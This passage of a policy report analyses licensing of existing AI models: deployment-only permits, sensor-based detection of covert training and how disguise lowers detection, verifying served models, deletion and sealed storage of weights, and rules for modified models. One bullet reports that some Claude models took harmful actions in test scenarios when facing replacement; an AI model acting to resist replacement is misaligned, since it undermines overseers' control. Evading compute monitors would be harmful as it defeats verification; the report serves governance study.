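After the evaluation, the authority would refuse a licence or grant one with conditions. The drug panels judged each claimed use of a drug separately, so a drug could lose one use and keep another. An AI licence could similarly let a model answer questions from the public but restrict its work on cybersecurity to vetted customers.

Finally, both the provisional permit and the full licence need an expiry date. If a provisional permit lapses unless the holder submits its evidence in time, the holder has a reason to hurry, which chemical manufacturers never had. It is harder to decide what should happen when a holder submits everything on time but the authority is too overloaded to respond before the permit expires. Letting the permit lapse would shut down a useful service through no fault of its operator, but extending it automatically would exempt the operator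 for as long as the backlog lasted. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an existing licence for a continuing activity generally stays valid until the agency decides on a timely renewal application. Congress would have to override that rule if it wanted a firm end date. It could allow a single extension, during which the operator may keep serving existing customers but not take on new ones.

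## Permits to run an existing model but not to train it further

A deployment-only permit lets a company keep serving an existing model but not change its weights. No published proposal fully describes one, but drafters could combine parts of several proposals to create it.

The permit would identify the model by the fingerprint of its weights and the data centre by its entry in the chip register. The operator would declare what its chips are doing, and inspectors would check that they are used only to run models on an approved list. The permit would either forbid further training or set a small allowance, such as MIRI's 10^23 FLOP per run. It would also need an expiry date and grounds for earlier revocation, for example if new tests showed that the model was more dangerous than previously thought.

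A permit to run a model but not train it further suits a model that runs only in large data centres. It would also bind companies that host an open-weight model, but not people who run a downloaded copy on a few chips of their own. MIRI's draft would leave such small numbers of chips unmonitored.

### How inspectors could tell inference from training

In a training step, the chips run the model forward to produce an output, run it backward to work out how each weight should change, and then update the weights. Inference involves only the forward run. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these phases together about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because the mix of user requests changes constantly.

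Training a model needs much more communication between chips than running one. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors could require slow network cables, which would leave a data centre able to serve existing models but not to train large ones. This works for the algorithms of 2025 but might not work for later ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks for clusters of thousands of chips. The three technical layers are security features that make the chip log its own activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Security features on the chip would reveal the most, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's maker, and owners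 might have to replace insecure chips. Some of the external devices could be fitted to existing chips, which makes them more useful for grandfathered data centres. States could start using whistleblowers and interviews almost at once, though nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal group of conspirators. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they expect that a determined state could defeat the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress.

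Four studies measured how well sensors detect training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw and temperature. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe, but its detector learned only from examples of permitted work and flagged everything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

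| Study | Undisguised training detected | False alarms | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.9% | 3.1% | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 94–100% | No separate figure (97% accuracy overall) | 48–88% in the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% | One in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% in five minutes | 1% | At least 27% in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |

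Collecting a chip's own readings doesn't measurably slow it, whereas more detailed profiling software makes the work take at least thirteen times as long. But the operator's software reports the chip's readings, so inspectors could rely on them only if the chip had tamper-resistant hardware. An inspector's own probe avoids that problem but requires physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site.

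Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, a data centre with a probe on each of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once. The detector also needs complete and honest recordings of permitted work. With flawed recordings, it can miss training without any sign that something is wrong, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the detector on known training from time to time.

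A meter for the whole building is much easier to manage. The simulation assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent for each day-long test, so a data centre tested daily would be falsely flagged about once every three years. However, the simulated training run used 90 percent of the AI chips' power, so these figures apply only to very large runs. Other work with a similar cycle in power use would also set off the meter, because it detects the regular cycle rather than training itself.

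Disguising training also slowed it by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The disguise that worked best against the simulated meter required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result, at least in small experiments.

Power readings are weaker evidence of how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to a machine's whole capacity. Rerunning the declared work and adding other restrictions cut this to about 6 percent in the best case. Six percent of the capacity of a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two days.

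### Confirming which model is running

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each one is selected partly at random. The randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. If the operator discloses the seed, an inspector with a copy of the approved model can run the same request and should get almost the same answer.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98 percent of tokens matched when the operator and the inspector both ran the same model correctly. The rest differed because machines round numbers slightly differently. When the operator used a heavily compressed version of the model, the test could distinguish it from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. The test requires no extra computing by the operator and only a moderate amount by the inspector, since a model can process a finished answer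 three to five times as fast as it can write one.

A similar test can help keep a permitted model's weights at the declared site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to limit how much of a model an attacker could smuggle out inside its answers. The paper estimates that the test would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. It gives a false-positive rate of below 1 percent in the abstract but 0.01 percent in the text, which would mean up to 10,000 false alarms or 100 for every million items checked.

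Honest operators could fail these tests too. Karvonen and colleagues mention an evaluation of companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions matched the reference version's tool use only 61 to 72 percent of the time. An authority would have to decide which compressed versions and software set-ups count as the approved model. If it accepts a wide range, small changes become harder to detect.

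For a private model, inspectors would also need access to the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters for this that both sides can physically secure. In principle, a cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust such a cluster, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a fairly small model.

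Matching answers show that the approved model produced them, but the chips could also have done other work. To help detect such work, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record a fingerprint and a time for all data entering or leaving the data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work accounts for that data. Combined with power readings and reruns of randomly chosen requests, these records could give a fairly complete picture of what a site is doing. No published test has combined all three methods in a working data centre.

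### Metered licences and revocation

A metered licence, like the offline licensing in the Compute Pause Button, would let the authority enforce the expiry date through the chip, which stops when its allowance runs out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design in which each licence is a small file that allows one named chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of its operation. The regulator signs the file cryptographically to prevent forgery, and a serial number stops the owner from using it twice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some chip functions.

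The authority could refuse to renew a licence if the operator broke the rules or the risk increased. Keep the Future Human suggests that each licence cover so little work that it needs almost continuous renewal, so a regulator can switch a model off by withholding the next licence. But if the licence names only the chip, withholding it stops every model running on that chip. To withdraw one model without stopping the others, the authority would have to remove it from the approved list and rely on inspectors, or on a chip that can check which model it is running, to enforce the removal.

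Counting clock cycles does not show whether a chip was used for inference or training. At 10^15 operations per second for each chip, a site with 100,000 H100s performs 10^23 operations in 17 minutes, so the authority would have to renew licences every few minutes to keep each one below MIRI's limit for further training. Even then, it would need other evidence of what the chips had done. Metering is better suited to ending permission than to enforcing the ban on training.

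### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, the model has to produce the answers that the algorithm scores. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model has to keep producing new answers because every update changes its behaviour. Producing them is inference, so much of what a sensor records during reinforcement learning looks like a model serving users.

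The share of training time spent generating answers varies a great deal. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 percent when training a model on code and 91 percent on mathematics, rising above 95 percent when the limit on answer length was doubled. In the first stage of reinforcement learning described in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the share was only 37 percent for one model and 23 percent for a larger one. In the second stage, with longer answers, it was 81 percent for the smaller model and 87 percent for the larger one. Each step of that stage took about 15 minutes for the larger model, of which generation took 13.

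This matters for the detectors because Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is most recognisable by its weight updates. Their recordings last five seconds and contain at least one complete update. Inspectors would have to watch a reinforcement-learning run for much longer to be sure of seeing one. Neither their study nor Kimpson's included reinforcement learning, so the high detection rates in the table may not carry over to it.

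Drafters would also need to decide whether the computation used to generate answers counts towards a limit on further training. If generation took 90 percent of the computation and the permit counted only the updates, a run could use ten times the computation stated in the limit. The published shares measure time rather than FLOP, so the real factor could be higher or lower. Counting all computation used to change the weights would be better, but an inspector would then need to know why a model was answering questions. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, and notes that the literature has no comprehensive framework for governing inference.

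### Whether existing models are safe to run

This monitoring would be pointless if running the approved models were itself too dangerous. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that it was not, and Barnett made the same judgement in 2026. But Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous system broadly, as a model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop a model that could, or be modified to do either. By that definition, a model that automates AI research would be too dangerous to run, even if it were harmless in every other use.

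It is uncertain how close existing models are to that point. Barnett writes that AI companies are racing to automate AI research, and that nobody knows how to measure whether a particular system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI does the research, it could produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. Regulators who misjudged a model would therefore have little time to change its permit.

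One could argue that the premise has failed, since Barnett asks only whether a model can substantially help. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some large technology companies already credited AI with writing a substantial fraction of their code, and developers have released more capable models since. A model that helped find more efficient training methods could also make up for a limit on training compute.

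A supporter of the permits could reply that writing code is only one part of research, and that Barnett, despite the broad definition, still counted existing systems as safe enough to run. Under an agreement like MIRI's, medium-sized experiments would also need inspectors' approval, and the rules would ban much of the research, whether people or AI did it.

Without a reliable measurement, neither side can prove its case. The premise is easier to defend for the several hundred older models that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2025 than for the newest and most capable ones. Delaying an agreement makes the problem worse, because MIRI's draft would treat every model finished before the agreement takes effect as existing. If developers automate AI research before then, companies could keep running the models that do this research unless governments also restrict inference.

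An authority could still test models for their ability to do AI research before putting them on the approved list. Models that did poorly would get an ordinary permit, and those that did well or had unclear results would get one with controls on use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one such control, software that screens all prompts, tool use and outputs for forbidden research. AI companies already screen for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive this screening is. Screening for forbidden research would also have to cover virtually every cluster able to run the model, including small ones, since inference needs few chips. Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model may prove prohibitively difficult, and that it would cost far less never to train one.

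### Use by the public and use by the developer

A permit that allows inference without further conditions would let the developer use the model for its own research as well as sell it to the public. Public access is the greater worry for most kinds of misuse, because millions of people can try to make the model do harm. But if the worry is automated AI research, internal use is probably more dangerous, because the developer has the chips, code and data to act on the model's suggestions. Withholding the model from the public would not reduce that danger. Barnett argues that if a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model but didn't release it, governments would still need to monitor how the developer used it and watch for stolen weights.

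Drafters could write separate permits for public use of the model and for the developer's own use. The first could require filters against misuse, and the second could either exclude AI research or allow it under inspection. The second would be harder to enforce, since a developer's engineers may use the same model for research and for routine product maintenance.

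## Withdrawing and deleting existing models

An authority that refuses or revokes a permit has to tell the developer what to do with the model. It can end public access to the model, stop everyone from running it, or order every copy of the weights destroyed.

| Act | What it achieves | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending public access | Customers can't misuse the model, but the developer can still use it, for example for AI research | Anyone who tries to use the service |
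| Ending all use | The developer loses the model too, until someone switches it back on | Inspectors at every site with enough chips to run it |
| Destroying every copy | Anyone who wants the model back has to train it again | Inspectors can check particular machines, but nobody can rule out a copy elsewhere |

Ending public access to a model is easier than ending all use of it or deleting it. The American export controls of June 2026 cut off many users of two Anthropic models, but Anthropic kept the weights. Ending all use requires the same kind of monitoring as a deployment-only permit, for as long as the weights exist. Of the proposals compared earlier, only ControlAI's gives a regulator the power to delete AI systems.

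### Why a developer can't prove deletion to a rival

If the United States ordered a company to delete a model, it would have difficulty convincing China that the model was gone, because copies accumulate from training onward. Barnett explains that developers train a frontier model as many instances on different chips and save numerous checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. A three-month run that saved a checkpoint every hour would produce more than 2,000, though the developer might overwrite most of them. After release, the company copies the weights to every data centre that serves the model, and probably to backups. It can erase all the copies it knows of, but others might remain.

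Each copy is also easy to carry away. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, which is already a little low for Kimi K3. That model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), so it takes up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter and 5.6 terabytes at sixteen. Even the larger version fits on one large hard drive. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Copying leaves the original intact, so an inspector can't detect it by finding a shortfall, as they could with missing plutonium.

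Complete records wouldn't prove that every copy of a model had been deleted. Barnett notes that someone could extract weights through side channels, such as a chip's power use, even if tamper-proof logs covered the whole training run. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it has the hardware. A spy or an employee may also have copied the weights before monitoring began.

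Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Governments would have to keep monitoring the developer of a dangerous model even after it deleted the weights, so requiring deletion would take almost as much monitoring as banning use.

Computer scientists have a method for proving that one particular device has erased its memory. In the earliest software version, which Perito and Tsudik published in 2010, the verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory and then asks for proof that the device has stored it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that holds all of it has no room for what was there before. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines erasure as successful if, at some moment, the device's memory matches the verifier's data, which must be as large as the device's writable memory. In a 2011 protocol, the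 verifier sends less data because the device computes what fills its memory from a short random value.

A device can cheat by having an accomplice elsewhere produce the answer. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), every software protocol up to 2019 assumed that the device had no outside contact during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) weakens this assumption and proves three protocols secure against a device with an outside accomplice, provided that the two communicate relatively slowly.

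Such a protocol could show that a given server in a data centre no longer held the weights when the test ended. The verifier would have to know how much memory the server has, since an undeclared drive would defeat the test. Filling the 8 petabytes of chip memory in a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about a week over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, and filling the disks would add to that. Even if every declared machine passed, the developer could still have a copy of the weights on a drive stored elsewhere.

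One alternative is unlearning, which means training the dangerous knowledge out of a model while keeping the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts this one to five years away, rates current techniques as insufficient and warns that the task may be intractable for advanced AI. Even after unlearning, the developer would still have to delete the original version and prove it had done so.

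### Models that people have already downloaded

Nobody can recall open weights, so governments can no longer withdraw a good deal of existing capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model on sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, on 1 September. If governments had withdrawn every closed model released up to that day, anyone with the hardware could still have got about the same average performance by downloading Kimi.

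Open models' lag behind closed ones grows each day until the next strong open release. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a typical lag of about four months. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models are probably further behind the best models in existence. An open model with the same overall score as a closed one may also be much weaker at the one task a regulator worries about. Withdrawing closed models therefore makes most sense for the newest ones, or for an ability that no open model has yet.

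Authorities could still make a downloaded model much harder to use by ordering hosting companies to stop offering it. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 rent access from these companies, so an order would cut them off without anyone having to find the downloaded copies. MIRI's 16-chip limit wouldn't keep the model out of unmonitored clusters. At four bits per parameter, its weights wouldn't fit in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s, but they would fit on 16 H200s, which have more memory and count as the same number of H100-equivalents. Anyone running the model this way would need hardware that costs several hundred thousand dollars.

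Governments could also order repositories to take the files down. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the central place where developers publish open models. In mid-2025 it hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. A takedown would slow new downloads, though people who already had the files could share them directly. The original developer could stop publishing updates and fixes, and a law could ban companies from selling products built on the model. Established companies would mostly obey because they are audited and have customers and assets to lose.

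In January 2025, as Italy's data-protection authority moved against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the company's chatbot disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights. Private licence terms are even weaker. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

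### Deletion orders in American consumer law

The closest legal precedent comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law. Since 2019 it has ordered companies to delete models that they built with unlawfully obtained or misused data. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, goes through the cases, which include these:

| Company | Year of order | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete besides the data |
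|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Harvesting Facebook users' data by deception | Any algorithms that came from the data "in whole or in part" |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | Models developed with the photos |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collecting children's data through a weight-loss app | Models developed with the children's data |
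| Ring | 2023 | Its treatment of customers' video recordings | Models developed from reviewing the recordings, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Edmodo | 2023 | Collecting children's data through an educational service | Models developed with the data |
| Rite Aid | 2024 | Face recognition that misidentified customers as criminals | Models derived from the customers' images |
| Avast | 2024 | Selling browsing data | Models and software based on the data |

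The FTC has not used the remedy every time it could. In 2019 it fined Google over children's data on YouTube but did not order it to delete the algorithms. In 2023 it barred Amazon from using certain voice recordings in future models but let it keep those it had already trained.

The FTC relied largely on the companies' own statements to check compliance. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models, and it reported in January 2022 that it had done so, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024). The order also imposed twenty years of reporting and compliance duties (Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*). WW International had to submit a sworn statement under penalty of perjury (Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022)). Rite Aid had to direct third parties to delete their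 copies as well, according to the FTC. A similar rule would be useful for a model that a developer has shared with known partners.

Deletion can come many years after a company obtains the training data. Clarifai received three million photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014 and trained face-recognition models on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026, twelve years later, that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai says it has deleted the models too. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and its settlement with OkCupid didn't require any deletion.

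A sworn statement is somewhat credible within one country, where managers can go to prison for lying and a dissatisfied employee can report them. But China and the United States would have little reason to trust sworn statements from each other's executives about a model of military value.

The FTC's legal reasoning is also hard to apply to licensing. The FTC argues that companies shouldn't profit from illegally collected data, whereas a licensing regime would mostly deal with models whose training was lawful at the time. Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* observes that regulators and litigants have begun to seek deletion of AI whose use causes harm, even if nothing was wrong with its creation. That is closer to what a licensing authority would need, but Lee thinks the remedy is often inappropriate.

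Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that deletion can be grossly disproportionate. Under the FTC's usual wording, a company must destroy a model if any of the training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. Wilf-Townsend thinks the orders so far were plausibly proportionate, but cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and warns that a small claim could put a company's most valuable asset at risk. When the article appeared, no statute dealt specifically with model deletion and no court had ruled on it. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and the public, and whether a milder remedy would be enough. The first factor would favor a developer that had obeyed the law, so the authority would have to show that the model was very dangerous and that banning its use wasn't enough.

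The FTC may be losing interest in deletion remedies. Asked about them in March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that all options were on the table but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

### The reaction to the retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawing a popular model is also politically difficult, as OpenAI found when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested because they liked GPT-4o's manner, and some described it as a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman said that paying subscribers would get it back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

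OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in January 2026, when it gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's audience at the time, that could have been several hundred thousand people. Thousands objected, but the company removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It kept the model available to programmers for the time being.

Users who lost GPT-4o still had access to models about as capable. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* combines four benchmarks into one score, on which the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5. OpenAI also had a newer model to offer them, but they wanted the particular model they were used to. A government that withdrew the most capable models might have only weaker ones to offer, and the withdrawal would affect businesses as well as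 people who enjoyed the conversation.

The two attempts suggest that advance notice and a gradual decline in use make withdrawal easier. But a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would usually want to withdraw a recent model quickly, while many people still depend on it.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons:

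- In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement, so a less final retirement might make such behaviour less likely.
- Some users value a particular model.
- Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though Anthropic regards this as uncertain.

A legal duty to delete would override the promise. The third reason is the most relevant to a regulator, which might need an old model to investigate an accident or to rerun work that an operator declared years earlier. A stored copy meets that need without public access. However, the promise also means Anthropic will accumulate a complete set of its past models, and any regime meant to end their use would have to guard that set.

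### Sealed storage under joint custody

Two governments could lock up a model instead of deleting it. The developer would encrypt the weights, and the governments would split the key so that neither half was useful alone. The encrypted file would go into a guarded vault with no network connection. Before sealing it, inspectors from both sides would test the model on a computer they had secured together and record the model's fingerprint.

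Nepal used a simpler version for weapons. After the 2006 peace agreement, Maoist fighters put their guns into containers and kept the keys, while the United Nations monitored the containers with cameras and alarms. The fighters registered about 3,500 weapons for some 19,600 verified fighters, and critics suspected they had hidden more. Sealed storage of weights has the same weakness, because it accounts only for the copy in the vault. The developer would still have to delete all other copies, and couldn't prove that it had.

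The developer of a sealed model might get it back, for example if evaluators later find it safe. An honest developer therefore has less reason to keep a secret copy than if the model had to be deleted. A government that suspects its rival of keeping a secret copy might still want one of its own.

The vault also gives thieves a known target. An encrypted file is useless to them without both halves of the key, but they could try to get the weights while inspectors are testing the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that would remove hidden signals, such as those in the timing of messages, from the data leaving a site, and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would cover only data sent over wires, so guards would still have to search people for drives.

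If one government could open the vault alone, it could break out much faster than if the model had been deleted. Retraining a 10^26 FLOP model on 100,000 H100s would take about twelve days, whereas a government with the whole key could copy the weights and have the model running within hours. Splitting the key between two governments prevents this as long as they don't collude and neither steals the other's half. It also lets either government make the stored copy permanently unreadable by destroying its own half, without having to trust the other.

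## Which changes to a model end its exemption

An exemption for existing models needs a rule for when a changed model counts as new. Most models that predate a licensing regime would stay in service, and their developers would keep changing them. Companies correct a popular model's faults, train it on newer data and teach it new skills, often without changing its name. If the exemption survived all of these changes, a developer could gradually rebuild a 2025 model and never apply for a licence. But if any change ended the exemption, developers would lose it even for repairing a fault.

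For AI models, the exemption could end when:

- further training exceeds a set share of the compute that went into the original model (relative compute);
- further training exceeds a fixed number of FLOP, whatever the size of the model (absolute compute);
- tests show that the model's abilities have changed (measured capability); or
- someone puts the model to a new kind of use (intended use).

Legislators and researchers wrote most published versions of these tests for a related purpose, such as deciding who is responsible for a modified model. Drafters could also use them to decide when a model loses its exemption.

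### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act doesn't define when a modified general-purpose model becomes a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model (a "downstream modifier") as a provider with its own legal duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

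If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it doesn't. These limits can be much stricter than the normal one. The fixed limit is a tenth of the normal limit for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and about a ninetieth for one trained with 9 × 10^24, just below the systemic-risk threshold. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a tighter limit.

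The Commission chose a relative test because processing the same amount of new training data takes more compute in a larger model. A flat limit would restrict changes to large models more than changes to small ones.

Most modifiers who cross the threshold only have to document their own changes and the data they used. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier has the full set of duties, including notifying the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold at present.

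It is unclear who must document changes below the threshold. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers that the original provider stays responsible even for changes it didn't make. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider what they changed, so Orrick advises providers to require this by contract.

Compute estimates can be imprecise enough to affect whether a change near the threshold crosses it. Providers may use any estimate that they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. If a model is reported at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be from 3.5 to 6.5 × 10^25, and a third of it from 1.2 to 2.2 × 10^25. For models with systemic risk, the count includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which the developer distilled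 this one.

### Further training by the original developer

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the company that made the model. Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything its provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) sums this up as "never a new model".

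A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and put it on the European market in July 2025, just before the cut-off, would have until August 2027 to comply. The developer is best placed to improve the model, but it faces no limit on how much training compute it can add. Even if it added another 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the result would still count as the July model and keep the 2027 deadline. Anyone else who modifies the model does face a limit, and a customer who added 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to comply at once.

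This arrangement makes sense for a model the law already covers, because the provider must keep its documentation up to date and continue assessing the risks. It makes less sense during the transition period, when those duties haven't begun for older models.

A developer can't use the rule to turn an old model into an entirely new one, because a new large pretraining run starts a new life cycle. But the guidelines don't settle whether continuing to pretrain from the old weights on a large new body of data also starts one. The developer could call this further development of the old model, while the Commission could call it a second foundational run.

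It can also be hard to tell whether the developer or a customer has changed a model. Customers often fine-tune a model through the developer's programming interface, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may indicate who modified the model, which suggests that some of this fine-tuning could count as the developer's own. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that operational control of the resulting system is also a factor under a later FAQ from the EU's AI Office.

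The Commission first proposed a far stricter rule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the April 2025 draft would have treated a model as new once its own developer added more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 0.006 percent of the compute in the July example, so many ordinary updates would have created a new model. The draft also had a separate test, absent from the final text, for modifiers who pushed a model's total past 10^25 FLOP. A company could now raise the total compute of someone else's model from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, crossing the systemic-risk threshold, without reaching the one-third criterion.

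Some lawyers wanted the exemption to cover every modified version. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published shortly before the final guidelines, called it "farcical" to regulate a minor tweak while the whole original model was exempt. The law firm added that a modifier could hardly explain changes to an architecture that nobody had documented. The one-third rule addresses the first objection, and limiting most modifiers' duties to their own changes partly addresses the second. An exemption for every version would have let customers, too, retrain old models without limit.

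### Other limits on compute

California's legislature passed an absolute test in 2024 as part of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning with less compute would have produced a "covered model derivative", a class that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

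For a model trained with 10^26 operations, California's limit would have allowed fine-tuning with up to 30 percent of the original compute, close to the European limit of 33 percent. For a model trained with ten times as many operations, it would have allowed only 3 percent. The cost test would have become more important as computing got cheaper. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 operations at $100 million. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, so prices could fall by two-thirds before fine-tuning of that size fell below the cost threshold.

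Pistillo and Villalobos propose a limit of 15 percent of the original training compute. They wanted to stop developers from training a model to just below the American reporting threshold and then adding the rest as fine-tuning. Their figure comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how a model's prediction error falls as developers add compute. The error in those experiments varied by about 1 percent by chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2 percent to be fairly sure to be real. If the error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, a 2 percent improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15.

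Smaller amounts of further training would not end a model's exemption, because ordinary fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as pretraining and regulators couldn't track it all. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

The derivation gives the 15 percent limit a clearer basis than the European one-third limit has, but it uses the average improvement from general training. Training a model for one skill may take much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. A dangerous ability could therefore appear well before the 15 percent limit, which marks the point where a broad improvement becomes detectable.

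Exceeding MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP per run breaks the agreement instead of turning the old model into a new one that needs a licence. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including self-play and training in planned stages, so an inspector could argue that several connected rounds of training are a single run.

### Tests of capability and use

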